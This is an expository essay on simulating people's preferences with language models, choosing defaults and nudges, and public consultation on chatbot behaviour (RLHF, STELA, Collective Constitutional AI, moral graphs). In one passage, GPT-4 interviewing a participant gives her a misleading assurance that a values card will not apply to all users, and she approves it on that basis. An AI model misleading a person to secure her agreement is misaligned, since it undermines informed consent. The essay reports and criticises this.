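Language models can also imitate particular people. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer survey questions as that person would. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, the model matched people's answers 85% as accurately as they matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if someone repeats 80 of her 100 answers and the model gets 68 of the 100 right, it scores 85%. Models that received only demographic facts about a person did worse, and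 their accuracy varied more between racial and ideological groups.

A model can score highly on this kind of measure while capturing little about how individuals differ. If 90% of people agree with a statement, a model that always predicts agreement will be right 90% of the time but wrong about everyone who disagrees. Correlations between real and simulated answers are more informative because they show whether the model can distinguish between people.

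In a 2025 "mega-study", Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and other researchers tested what they call digital twins, which they built from people's answers to a long series of earlier questions. They compared the twins' answers with the people's own in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation was only about 0.2. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

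Because of those failures, an agency that replaced a survey with simulated residents would tend to underestimate disagreement, and would make its worst mistakes about people whom consultations already often miss. Newer models may do better than those in either study, but an agency would still need to check their accuracy separately for each group affected by its decision, since a good average could conceal a poor result for a small minority.

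### From present answers to considered ones

Predicting what someone will say today is different from predicting what she would say after reflection. Park and colleagues compared their simulated people's answers with those the participants gave without any briefing or discussion. A model with a perfect score would reproduce the participants' answers, including any that rested on ignorance or the wording of the question.

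A model's overall accuracy could be misleading. In the second Manchester jury, six of the 17 members changed their minds about university researchers, but the total stayed the same. A model that predicted no change would have been right about the total and about 11 members, but wrong about all six who changed their minds.

Deliberative polls could provide a proper test of such predictions. Researchers would interview the participants beforehand, build a simulated version of each one, and give it the same briefing materials and witness statements. They would record each simulation's predictions before the event, then compare them with the participants' private answers at the end. Using a new event would ensure that the outcome was not in the model's training data.

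The predictions should beat two simple alternatives, one assuming that nobody changes and the other that everybody moves by the average amount seen in earlier events. Researchers should also report the model's accuracy separately for people who changed their minds. As in any deliberative poll, they would need a control group to show how much of the change is unrelated to the event.

To test whether the order of the arguments matters, the researchers could give them to the simulated participants in several orders and randomly vary the order for the real participants. If the simulated participants reached the same conclusion every time, that would be reassuring only if the real participants did too, because otherwise the finding would apply only to the model.

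Someone also has to decide which answer counts as the considered one. Much of the change in opinion at America in One Room had disappeared ten months later, so a model could predict participants' views correctly at only one of those times. Researchers could ask participants which answer they stand by, and test whether the model predicts their choice. They should ask before revealing the model's prediction, because people may defer to it. Railton warned of a similar problem, since merely reflecting on one's preferences tends to change them.

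Success in such a test would show only that a model can predict the effect of a few days' information and discussion. Nobody can observe what a person would want with complete knowledge and unlimited imagination, so the further a prediction goes beyond the kind of deliberation people have tried, the less evidence the test provides about it.

### If the predictions were perfect

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, argue that even if a model could predict people's considered judgements without error, there would still be something wrong with letting it decide for them. They are discussing who should choose the questions that scientists study. They draw on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who holds that the people affected settle what is significant by deliberating about it. An AI system that chose for them would bypass that deliberation even if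 it chose correctly.

They compare this to an election. Even if an AI system could predict the winner with certainty, its prediction wouldn't replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting.

Predicting people's values could be possible even if Heidari and Mohseni are right that values are not fixed facts waiting to be discovered. A friend may correctly guess which flat a couple will choose before either of them has made up their mind. The point about authority is harder to answer because it applies even when the prediction is accurate. The friend has no right to sign the lease for the couple, even if he is certain which flat they will pick.

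The best reply is that people often have no chance to deliberate, and in those cases a prediction doesn't bypass any deliberation. An unconscious patient can't discuss her treatment, so predicting what she would choose takes no decision away from her. In public policy, too, the usual alternative to a prediction is an official's guess rather than a well-run assembly. Heidari and Mohseni concede that scientists and funders already choose most research questions with little input from the people affected. They welcome AI systems that aggregate preferences and propose research agendas, and would delegate many routine choices.

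This reply justifies using predictions when nobody can ask the people concerned, or when the decision is too minor to be worth a meeting, but not as a substitute for asking them about important decisions. For those decisions, Heidari and Mohseni would have people set the standards for judging an AI system's proposals, adopt a proposal only for reasons they can state, and keep real authority to reject it. An agency planning a reservoir could use a model to find out which facts would matter most to residents and which groups its survey had missed. But if the agency told residents before the vote that better-informed versions of themselves would support the plan, some might go along with it because they assumed the prediction was more reliable than their own judgment.

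## Deciding on defaults and other choice architecture

An agency can put off building a reservoir if it can't work out what residents want, but a cafeteria director has to put the food somewhere. Employers have the same problem with pensions, because a new employee who does nothing has to end up either in the plan or out of it. An employer could require everyone to choose before their first payday, but that requirement is also choice architecture.

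Choosing defaults and other choice architecture by people's own preferences is circular, because the arrangement affects what people prefer and therefore how they would judge it.

### The cafeteria director's test

In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein say they want to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". A cafeteria director, for example, is supposed to follow her customers' views on diet rather than her own. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), Sunstein adds that the ultimate aim is people's welfare, and that their own judgements are a good but imperfect way to check whether a nudge has improved it.

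The director can't apply this test by giving the best spot to whatever customers would choose on their own, because she can't learn that from her sales figures. As Häußermann (2019) explains in *Nudging and Participation*, the director has only ever seen customers choose from a counter that somebody had arranged.

Sunstein and Thaler's fallback is to arrange the food in whatever way would make customers best off, all things considered. Häußermann points out that the director would then be relying on what she thinks is good for them. This is easy to miss because the example is about promoting healthy food, which hardly anyone opposes. He thinks people who rely on paternalism should defend it openly, though he doesn't object to paternalism as such. Arranging the food at random would clear the director of favouritism, but on some days it would still steer people towards cake for no reason.

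### Judging before or after the nudge

Sunstein thinks the test works well in many cases. In one of his examples, a professor named Edna has long meant to join her university's pension plan but has never got round to it. When the university starts enrolling staff automatically, she stays in and is glad. In another, Ted wants to stop smoking and manages it after the government requires graphic pictures of disease on cigarette packets. Both want the result before the nudge and approve of it afterwards, so it doesn't matter when we ask them.

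The timing does matter for Mary. Her default is a cheap health insurance plan, which she likes and doesn't want to leave. If her default were an expensive plan with better cover, she would like that one just as much. Thomas, who is seriously ill, agrees to an operation when his doctor recommends it and stresses what he could lose by refusing. If the doctor had advised against it and stressed what he could lose by going ahead, Thomas would have followed that advice too.

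Neither of them had a preference beforehand, and each would approve of either outcome, so Sunstein concedes that the test can't show which outcome is better. Somebody has to investigate directly which would be better for Mary, or find out what informed people pick when they choose actively. But he argues that the test still rules out some nudges. Gretchen, who happily eats high-calorie meals, switches to salad when her employer moves it to the front, and finds that she likes it. If she had disliked the salad, the nudge would have failed the test. Sunstein admits that this may not be entirely comforting, and recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother.

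In *Better off, as judged by themselves*, Sugden (2017) replies that approval after a nudge can't settle the matter either. In his view, Thomas's preference varied with the context all along, and the doctor changed the context rather than giving him a new preference. If Thomas looks at a medical website shortly before surgery that presents the choice the other way round, he may wish he had refused. Because his judgement depends on the frame, nobody can use it to decide which frame to put him in. Sugden argues that Sunstein would have to assume a latent preference to choose between Thomas's judgements. Sugden, who helped to devise the SuperReasoner example, sees no psychological basis for that assumption.

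Sugden is right about Thomas, but how many people are like him is an empirical question. After a year, a researcher could show Mary a fair description of the other plan and ask whether she still wants to stay in hers. If her answer changes with each new description, her approval is worth little. If she is content with either plan after reading about both, her approval is more stable but still doesn't show which plan to make the default. Asking people before the nudge doesn't solve the problem, because they were already choosing within some arrangement. Gretchen's taste for high-calorie meals, for example, may come partly from the old layout of the counter.

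The two also disagree about how many people resemble Ted. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, large or small, and 70% said yes. Sugden objects that this sets a very low bar, and that the question began "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge. He would rather measure how often people use tools that restrain them. According to a news report he cites, a British betting firm with 2.7 million online customers offered a "panic button" that let them lock their own accounts, and they locked about 3,000 a week. That is one in 900 customers a week, or less than 6% a year even if nobody used the button twice. However, people with poor self-control may also fail to press the button, so the low figure doesn't show that few of them want help.

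### Preferences learned from experience

Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, look for preferences that a nudge doesn't create. They reject the view that people's approval afterwards is enough to justify a nudge, which Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul defended in 2019. One of their examples is a proposal to reduce food waste with smaller plates. Its supporters say large plates create an illusion that leads people to take too much, and that customers are just as satisfied with small ones. But plates also signal how much it is normal to eat, so a small plate may make people embarrassed to take more. Customer satisfaction doesn't show whether the small plates removed a bias or introduced one.

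An *agentic preference* is one a person develops by acting on an idea of who she wants to be, noticing how it feels and how others react, and adjusting. For example, someone who hopes to become an astronaut may find that she loves her astrochemistry course but keeps avoiding the gym. If this doesn't upset her, a research job on the ground may suit her better.

Fabian and Dold list seven signs that a preference is agentic. It has been through this kind of learning, serves a larger goal, fits into a coherent identity and turns out to be about as satisfying as the person expected. The person also acts on it repeatedly, without much thought and without forcing themselves. A preference need not show all seven. People's taste in music is likely to qualify, but a school-leaver's choice of degree probably doesn't, because she has had little chance to learn from similar choices.

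Before introducing a nudge, policymakers would have to establish that people have an agentic preference and that some bias is stopping them from acting on it. They could then ask a representative sample whether they agree to the nudge, and introduce it for everyone if enough people did. Fabian and Dold don't say how many would be enough, but they consider a simple majority "too low a bar". In their example, a university runs a trial and finds that a supermajority of student volunteers want to eat less and that large plates get in the way. The university publishes the results and polls all its students before changing anything.

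This procedure is stricter than asking people afterwards whether they are content, but it may not help the people whom nudges affect most. A customer who takes salad out of habit, without effort, doesn't need it at the front. The layout matters more to customers who hesitate, and by Fabian and Dold's signs, hesitation suggests that a preference isn't fully agentic. They partly answer this objection by saying that even settled preferences remain open to some biases, such as sticking with a default. Their proposed experiment also needs a comparison group who choose without bias, and it isn't clear what a neutral cafeteria counter would look like. In addition, students who never wanted to eat less would still get the small plate.

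The idea is less useful for pensions, since people rarely choose whether to join a plan and may not learn for decades how the choice turned out. Fabian and Dold themselves think that a traditional account of rational preferences justifies pension defaults more straightforwardly.

### Citizens who design their own nudges

Another way out of the circle is to let people decide together how to arrange their choices. Häußermann's *contractualist* version justifies a policy by the agreement of free and equal people. He thinks their preferences shift with the context but their values last longer, so they can agree in advance on a rule that holds them to their values. The classic example is Ulysses, who has his crew restrain him so that he can hear the Sirens' song without acting on it. Office workers who value their health might similarly agree to put the cake in a corner, without needing to know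 what any of them "truly" prefers at the counter.

Häußermann requires everyone affected to consent by taking part in the decision. That is feasible in a firm of thirty people but not in a city, where a jury of 17 residents can't consent for the rest, however well it reasons. Häußermann accepts that his approach may permit fewer nudges, and hopes that online tools will help more people take part. But even if everyone took part, some could still vote no. Ulysses asked his crew to restrain only himself, whereas 29 employees who outvote the thirtieth bind her to their values, so calling this self-binding would be misleading.

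A contractualist could reply with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's standard that principles must be ones nobody could reasonably reject. This covers people who are absent or outvoted, but somebody has to judge what they could reasonably reject, which is much closer to idealised reconstruction than to the real consent Häußermann wants.

*Towards a Liberal Behavioural Political Economy* (Dold and Lewis, 2024) develops the *constitutional approach* proposed by the economist Shaun Hargreaves Heap. Under this approach, policymakers should ask whether the rules leave people free to form their own preferences and give them the means to do so, such as education, varied media and perhaps a basic income. They shouldn't aim for a particular outcome, such as higher pension contributions or weight loss.

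The constitutional approach assumes less about absent people than the other proposals do. For example, a rule that employers must publish their reasons for a default and make opting out easy would protect everyone equally, without anyone needing to know what any employee prefers. But such rules allow many different defaults, so the employer still has to pick one, and the cafeteria director still has to choose what to put at the front.

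In *Individual autonomy and public deliberation in behavioral public policy*, Colin-Jaeger and Dold (2025) respond to the complaint that nudges may improve people's welfare without promoting their autonomy. They distinguish three meanings of autonomy: freedom of choice, agency and self-constitution. A cafeteria that moves the cake but keeps selling it preserves freedom of choice. Agency, as Dold and Lewis use the term, is the ability to form intentions and act freely on them. Self-constitution also includes reasoning about one's goals, aspirations and identity. For instance, a customer might ask herself how much she wants her life to revolve around her health.

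Colin-Jaeger and Dold suggest that mini-publics could ease some of the difficulties of self-constitution. They also want policymakers to pay less attention to individual choice situations and more to public deliberation about institutions. A mini-public on food at work might therefore spend more time on whether lunch breaks are long enough for a proper meal than on where to put the cake. It could give absent colleagues good reasons for its conclusions and some indication of what they might conclude themselves, but it could not make them more autonomous in the sense of self-constitution, because nobody can reason about another person's goals on their behalf.

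Much the same applies to the benefits that Dold and Lewis expect from citizen forums. They argue that taking part improves people's understanding, gives them a sense of ownership and makes the losers more willing to accept the result. But a forum of 50 people in a city of 500,000 includes one resident in 10,000, and almost everybody else will at most hear that it took place.

### What people think of nudges

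Sunstein reports that in surveys, strong majorities in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy and Australia endorse nudges towards healthy lifestyles. Sugden accepts this but doubts that it shows people want to be nudged themselves. They may think that other people need the help, and see being nudged themselves as a minor drawback. The study Sunstein cites on this point found the same level of approval whether the description referred to effects on "people" or on "you", but another study had conflicting results.

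Most people seem to have no opinion about nudging in general, and judge each nudge by its purpose and effects. According to *The impact on nudge acceptability judgements of framing and consultation* (Rafaï, Ribaillier and Jullien, 2022), people usually find default enrolment in retirement saving more acceptable than a default carbon fee on plane tickets. They also tend to rate changes of default as less acceptable and less effective than reminders, although defaults tend to work better. When researchers tell people how well each method works, they then tend to find defaults more acceptable than reminders.

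Support also depends on whether people compare policies. When they judge nudges side by side with traditional policies such as information campaigns, they strongly prefer the traditional ones. The preference is much weaker when they judge each policy on its own, and nudges then seem less paternalistic. A cafeteria director could therefore influence a survey's result by choosing between asking customers whether they approve of moving the fruit and asking whether they prefer that to an information campaign. She can learn from surveys what customers will tolerate, but the results, like her sales figures, depend partly on her own choices. Häußermann adds that public acceptance of a nudge doesn't justify it.

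Sunstein and the researcher Lucia Reisch found that people who trust their political institutions more also approve of nudges more. They suggested that support might rise if citizens helped to plan the nudges. Rafaï and colleagues knew of no earlier study of acceptability that had tested this. In August 2020 they recruited 171 people through social media and asked each of them to rate four nudges:

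- a university changes the default amount of sugar in its coffee machines
- a hotel tells guests how many previous guests reused their towels
- a government sends citizens text messages encouraging them to vote
- a company tracks working hours on employees' computers to reduce time spent on the internet

Some participants read that the decision followed a consultation with representatives of the people affected, while others read nothing about how the decision was made. Mentioning the consultation lowered ratings of the coffee machine and text message nudges but had no significant effect on the other two. Describing a nudge as increasing good behaviour instead of reducing bad behaviour also lowered ratings of those two nudges, though the two reductions were not additive.

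Rafaï and colleagues suggest that participants may have been annoyed by what looked like a pointless consultation, or may have thought less of the people who had agreed to the nudge. The sample was not representative, and the effect appeared in only two of four cases, so the study doesn't show that consultation generally backfires. But policymakers shouldn't assume that the public will think better of a nudge because a panel approved it. Most people would learn about a panel's decision much as these participants did, from a sentence in a description.

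Nobody in the experiment took part in a consultation, and Rafaï and colleagues point out that taking part may change people's minds even if reading about one doesn't. To test this, researchers would need to measure participants' views of several defaults before and after a full deliberation, and compare any changes with those in a control group. They should also survey people who only read about the result, because a default that participants come to support may remain unpopular with everyone else.

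### A pension default under both methods

The company in Goldin and Reck's study replaced opt-in enrolment with automatic enrolment. An analyst who reconstructs preferences asks how many employees would want to join if the default had no influence on them, whereas a staff panel would ask what rule the company should use to enrol people, and on what terms.

The analyst would start from the enrolment records. When a full analysis is impractical, Sunstein and Thaler suggest a rule of thumb: choose the default that the fewest people leave. Out of every 1,000 employees, 491 would leave the opt-in default by joining the plan, and only 141 would opt out after automatic enrolment, so the rule favours automatic enrolment. But Häußermann notes that the rule counts only people who choose consistently. It leaves out the other 368, who stay with whatever default they get and are the only people whose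 enrolment depends on it.

Goldin and Reck's two models give different estimates of what those 368 people want. Assuming that the people who leave a default are choosing what they prefer, each default would put this many of every 1,000 employees in the wrong place:

| Assumption about people who follow the default | Want to join but stay out under opt-in | Don't want to join but stay in under automatic enrolment |
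|---|---|---|
| They want the same as similar colleagues who choose consistently | 261 | 107 |
| They are closer to indifferent than those colleagues | 206 | 162 |

Automatic enrolment gives fewer people the wrong outcome on either assumption, so an analyst who only counted people would recommend it. But the company could reasonably think that taking money from someone's pay against her wishes is worse than leaving her out of a plan she would like to join. If she earns little and leaves within two years, she also loses the company's contributions. Opt-in would be the better default if an unwanted enrolment were more than 2.4 times as bad as a missed one on the first assumption, or more than about 1.3 times as bad on the second. The enrolment records can't show how to weigh the two errors, but a panel could discuss this.

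Suppose the company draws 24 employees by lot, with extra seats for low-paid staff. They hear from the plan's manager, a debt adviser and a former employee who left after a year. They might recommend automatic enrolment on condition that employees keep the company's contributions from the first day. They might instead recommend that the company ask every new employee to choose during the first week. They could also question the default contribution of 3% of pay, since the company matches contributions up to 6%. The analyst has records only for opt-in and for automatic enrolment at 3%, so he can't say how many people would stay enrolled if the default were 6%.

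The two methods could also disagree about the company's right to act. A panel might accept that most employees want to join and still object to deductions nobody has agreed to. The analyst would have no reason to change his estimate, because he was asked about employees' preferences, not the company's authority. The company would have to decide how much weight to give the objection, and it should publish both results when it does.

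The analyst's records include employees who stayed only briefly, which gives the analyst an advantage over the panel. A panel of current staff will contain too few of these people, who tend to be less keen to enrol. It also can't include future employees, whom the default mostly affects. The company could show the panel the enrolment figures for short-stay employees and invite some former employees to speak. After introducing a default, it could also describe both options to new employees and ask which they would choose.

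### When the deliberation is framed too

A panel on defaults has its own choice architecture, because its organisers decide who speaks first, what to call the proposals and which option to treat as the status quo. They could describe the same proposal as "automatic enrolment with a right to leave" or as "deducting 3% of pay from staff who haven't agreed". If the panel's answer depends on which description they use, the organisers have in effect chosen the default. Holding another deliberation to choose the description would not solve the problem, because that deliberation would also need a briefing, whose wording could affect the result.

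Discussion may remove some of the influence. Häußermann cites an experiment with policymakers from the World Bank and the British government in which group deliberation reduced two biases: persisting with something because of what they had already spent on it, and favouring evidence for what they already believed. But he says deliberation may leave other biases unchanged or make them worse.

Organisers can check how much framing matters, even though they can't eliminate it. As with the farmers and engineers in the reservoir example, half of the tables could hear the debt adviser first and the other half the plan's manager. Organisers could also vary how the proposal is described, using each combination of order and description equally often. If support for automatic enrolment is 80% in one version and 40% in another, they should publish both figures.

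Such a comparison needs more people than a typical jury has. If 50 people hear each of two versions and about 70% support the proposal, a gap of up to 18 percentage points could easily arise by chance. With 12 people per version, the figure is about 37 points. The true margins are wider because people at the same table influence one another. A panel of 24 could therefore detect only a very large effect. Its organisers could instead give everyone the version they had not heard at the end, let them change their votes and record how many do. This is a weaker check, since people may stick to their first answer to seem consistent.

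Parallel groups with independently written briefings can reveal assumptions that reversing the order of presentation would miss. One team may write its whole briefing about how to get people to save more, while another might ask whether some employees need the money now. An analyst who treats some choices as free of bias has also chosen a frame, and he can check how it affects his results by putting back the choices he discarded, as Bernheim and Rangel advise.

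If employees' answers keep changing with how the question is framed, they may have no settled preference for the company to follow, but it still needs a default for the next person it hires. It should defend that default on other grounds, such as protecting low-paid staff from unwanted deductions, and admit that these reasons are its own. It should also make the default easy to leave and remind employees of this after their first few payslips, when they know how much the deduction affects them.

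## Public deliberation about how AI systems should behave

A chatbot's developer has to decide how it should answer millions of people with different values. Developers have begun to consult the public about this, but many of the human judgements that shape chatbots come from a quicker method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Paid raters read two possible answers to the same request and pick the one they think is better. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices, and then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

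### What raters' comparisons leave out

Suppose a user asks whether to leave a secure job to open a bakery, and a rater has to choose between a blunt answer and a gentle one. Her choice may depend on which two answers she sees, since a blunt answer could seem refreshing next to a vague one and rude next to a warm one. The developer records only which answer she picked. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) point out in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that a comparison doesn't show why a rater preferred an answer, how strongly, or whether she judged by her own taste or by the public good.

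Combining the raters' choices loses more information. Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on d, the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If raters pick the blunt answer 60% of the time, d is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or 0.41. But d would be the same whether 60% of raters always wanted bluntness and 40% always wanted gentleness, or every rater was nearly indifferent and picked the blunt answer 60% of the time. Training would push the chatbot towards bluntness in both cases, although in the first case 40% of raters would get an answer they dislike.

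Researchers often treat such choices as if they were values. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely on preferences instead. They collected the papers by following citations from four influential ones, mostly about training with human feedback, so their sample probably overstates how common this practice is in the wider field.

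### Four ways of consulting the public

Several organisations have asked people more directly how AI systems should behave. Bergman, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind held discussions with members of four historically marginalised groups in the United States (*STELA*, 2024). Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, had the public propose rules and vote on them (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman used a chatbot to interview people about their values and arranged the results in what they call a moral graph (*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, 2024). OpenAI surveyed people about how its models should behave (*Collective alignment*, 2025).

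| Process | Who took part | What they judged | Contact with other people's views | What it produced | How organisers checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STELA | 44 Americans from four groups | Sample chatbot conversations | 90-minute discussions in small groups | 38 rules | Outside experts compared the rules with participants' comments |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 American adults | Short statements about how an AI should behave | Voting on one another's statements | A list of principles and an experimental model | Tests of the model's ability, bias and opinions |
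| Moral graph | 500 Americans | What matters in answering three difficult requests | Reading stories about other participants' values | 85 values and 100 links between them | A survey of participants |
| OpenAI's 2025 survey | Over 1,000 people worldwide | How OpenAI's models should behave | Individual survey | Changes to OpenAI's published rules | Comparison of people's views with the existing rules |

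Only STELA had people talk to one another.

### Discussing chatbot conversations

For STELA, the researchers recruited women, Latino Americans, African Americans and Southeast Asian Americans, and held two video sessions with each group. Experts on harmful speech listed the insults and stereotypes that each group faces. A language model then generated conversations on these themes, and the researchers selected ambiguous ones. Before the session, participants rated how appropriate the chatbot's responses were and gave their reasons. They then discussed each conversation with a moderator and rated the responses again in private.

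In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a doctorate. The chatbot first says the user is probably eligible, but after learning that the user has worked as a software engineer for five years, it says the user no longer counts as underprivileged. One participant said the chatbot should have admitted that it couldn't tell and sent the user to someone who could. A rater choosing between two answers could have rejected this one, but the developer would not have learned what was wrong with it. Three of the four groups objected to chatbots making assumptions about users, and the researchers combined these objections into one rule.

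Bergman and colleagues compared the 38 rules with those that developers had written for three models of the time. Rules about impartiality made up 21% of the STELA set, compared with 4% for DeepMind's Sparrow and none for Anthropic's Claude or Meta's Llama 2. Rules about avoiding harm made up 11% of the STELA set and between 30% and 73% of the developers' sets. The researchers suggest that people whose experiences have often been dismissed may care especially about fair treatment. However, the broader sample of Americans in Collective Constitutional AI also emphasised impartiality more than Anthropic had, so this concern may be common among the public.

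The sample conversations probably influenced the rules too. Human rights and long-term risks from AI appear in some developers' rules but barely or not at all in STELA's, perhaps because participants were discussing insults and stereotypes. The researchers partly guarded against this by asking participants in each group's first session which themes were missing. Having other Americans discuss the same conversations would show how much the rules depended on the groups and how much on the conversations.

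Bergman and colleagues say STELA was not fully deliberative, because participants didn't have to reach agreement. Two researchers, rather than the participants, wrote the rules from notes and transcripts, and kept any rule that either of them had identified. One person's objection could therefore become a rule, which helps preserve minority views but means the list doesn't show how many people supported each rule.

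### Voting on statements

In Constitutional AI, a training method developed at Anthropic, a language model compares possible answers using a written list of principles, called a constitution. Anthropic's own constitution drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Huang and colleagues replaced it with principles from the public, which they gathered on Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. Participants could add a statement only after voting on 30, or on all those available if there were fewer. They submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and irrelevant suggestions.

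The moderators counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model couldn't report anything. That made sense for a chatbot in 2023, but many AI systems can now send messages and use other software, so organisers today would need to let people vote on it.

To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used software that sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns. They multiplied the probability that a member of group A would agree with a statement by the same probability for group B:

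group-aware consensus = P(agree in A) × P(agree in B)

The researchers included statements that scored at least 0.723. If both groups like a statement equally, about 85% of each must agree for it to pass. If everyone in the larger group agrees but only 70% of the smaller group do, the score is 0.70 and the statement fails, even though about 89% of all participants support it. The researchers chose this cut-off to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, so the exact level has no independent justification.

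In this process, a large enough minority can block a statement if its members vote alike on other questions, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) isn't quite accurate in describing it as a kind of majority rule. But a small minority spread across both groups can't block a statement. If a statement offends 4% of each group and everybody else agrees with it, it scores 0.96 × 0.96, or 0.92, and passes easily. Because the process relies on votes, those people also have no opportunity to explain to the other 96% why they object.

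Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two did equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, but the model with the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. It also answered some controversial factual questions more directly. When the researchers asked whether the Moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists accept that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

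The public's model was two to three percentage points less likely to match Americans' answers to political survey questions, whatever their political group. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. The result makes sense if people want an impartial assistant rather than one that shares their politics, in which case a developer who tried to match the public's opinions would not have built what the public wanted.

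These tests don't establish that the model followed its constitution. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) says researchers had yet to investigate how closely such models follow particular principles. Researchers could test this by writing requests for which the two constitutions call for different answers, then asking participants to judge the answers without knowing which model produced them.

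### Different meanings of truthfulness

Even near-unanimous agreement with a statement may be misleading if people understand it differently. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined this in PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people in 75 countries described in their own words how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of responses, and no other value came up in more than a quarter. But some people who asked for truthfulness wanted sources, others wanted expert opinion, and others wanted unpopular views.

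Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a new diet works. It could link to the studies, report what most nutritionists think, or include dissenters the nutritionists consider cranks. Supporters of all three responses could vote for "The AI should be truthful" and then be unhappy with how the developer applied it. A single answer could sometimes satisfy all of them, so the disagreement may matter only in certain cases, but a vote on the general statement won't show which ones.

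People disagreed more openly about how human a chatbot should seem and how strict its safety restrictions should be. Many also distinguished between what a chatbot should do by default and on request. For example, someone might want plain answers by default but a warm, chatty companion when she asks for one. A rater comparing a plain answer with a chatty one can't express both preferences.

Respondents wrote only about 40 words each, so the 49% counts only those who thought to mention truthfulness. Many of the others presumably want it too. All the respondents were English-speaking online workers. Two people who independently classified a tenth of the responses agreed only moderately. These weaknesses make the exact percentages uncertain, but they don't cast doubt on the finding that people who use the same word can want different things.

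### How a moral graph works

Klingefjord and colleagues try to make values more precise by asking what people pay attention to when they choose. They define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to because she considers paying attention to them part of living well. When she chooses a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, she checks that it is open only for practical reasons, but looking for a place that suits a close conversation reflects something she values.

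In the trial, each participant chose one of three requests to a chatbot. The requests came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and someone who wanted to know what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider when responding. If the participant answered with a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 asked about similar choices in their own life and what they had attended to when making them. It then wrote a *values card*, with a title and a list of things to attend to, which the participant could ask it to change.

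A published transcript shows the strengths and risks of this method. One participant began by saying that abortion was murder. After several questions, she described how reading the Bible gave her confidence in her decisions, and GPT-4 produced a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage anybody to follow a false religion. GPT-4 told her that the card wouldn't guide interactions with all users, and she accepted it for fellow Christians only. But the researchers were collecting cards to guide a model that everyone would share. The interview revealed more about her values than her opening statement did, but the card was broader than the value she held, and she approved it relying on a misleading assurance.

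Participants then judged which values were wiser in a particular context. The researchers defined one value as wiser than another if someone who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The first might clarify what mattered about the second, or balance it with other concerns. GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people moving from one value to another, and each participant read three of them and said whether the person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers added an arrow to the graph from the old value to the new one.

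The homework request is a small example with three values: instilling discipline, igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. Participants thought that a parent concerned with motivation became wiser by moving from discipline to curiosity, because both are meant to produce a sense of achievement, and curiosity does so better. They saw no such relationship between curiosity and the family environment, so no arrow connects them.

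The researchers used PageRank, a method invented for ranking web pages, to find the winning values. PageRank models a visitor who starts at a random card. If an arrow leads from her current card, she follows it 85% of the time (the usual setting) and jumps to a random card the other 15%. If there is no arrow, she always jumps. A card's score is the share of time she spends there in the long run.

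If the only arrow runs from discipline to curiosity, discipline and the family environment each receive a score of b from random jumps. Curiosity receives b plus another 0.85b from visitors who follow the arrow. The scores must add up to 1, so 3.85b = 1 and b is about 0.26. The last column of the table adds an invented arrow from curiosity to the family environment.

| Value | Score with one arrow | Score with the invented second arrow |
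|---|---|---|
| Instilling discipline | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Igniting curiosity | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Fostering a healthy family environment | 0.26 | 0.47 |

With both arrows in place, curiosity and the family environment each have one incoming arrow, so counting arrows would produce a tie. PageRank puts the family environment first because it improves on curiosity, which improved on another value. This ranking is reasonable if people who accept each step would also accept the whole chain.

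With one arrow, curiosity scores almost twice as high as the family environment, although nobody judged it wiser. A developer who used the highest-scoring value would settle a question that participants had left open. Klingefjord and colleagues reduce this problem by finding winners separately for each context, but it could still arise when two unrelated values apply in the same context. If a third arrow ran from the family environment back to discipline, the graph would contain a cycle and all three values would score one third. The trial produced only one small cycle, and the researchers ignored the arrows in it.

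The 500 participants matched the American population by age, sex and political affiliation, and typically took 15 minutes. About 89% felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position in the graph. People who took part in two comparison votes on Polis gave lower ratings on all the questions about the process.

The researchers also looked at 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value was "Informed Autonomy", which came up in 22% of them. As more people took part, it rose to the top by PageRank but slipped slightly by direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the graph can reflect relevant experience without anyone naming experts in advance. The result is encouraging, but it concerns a single value, expressed by about 13 of these participants, on one topic.

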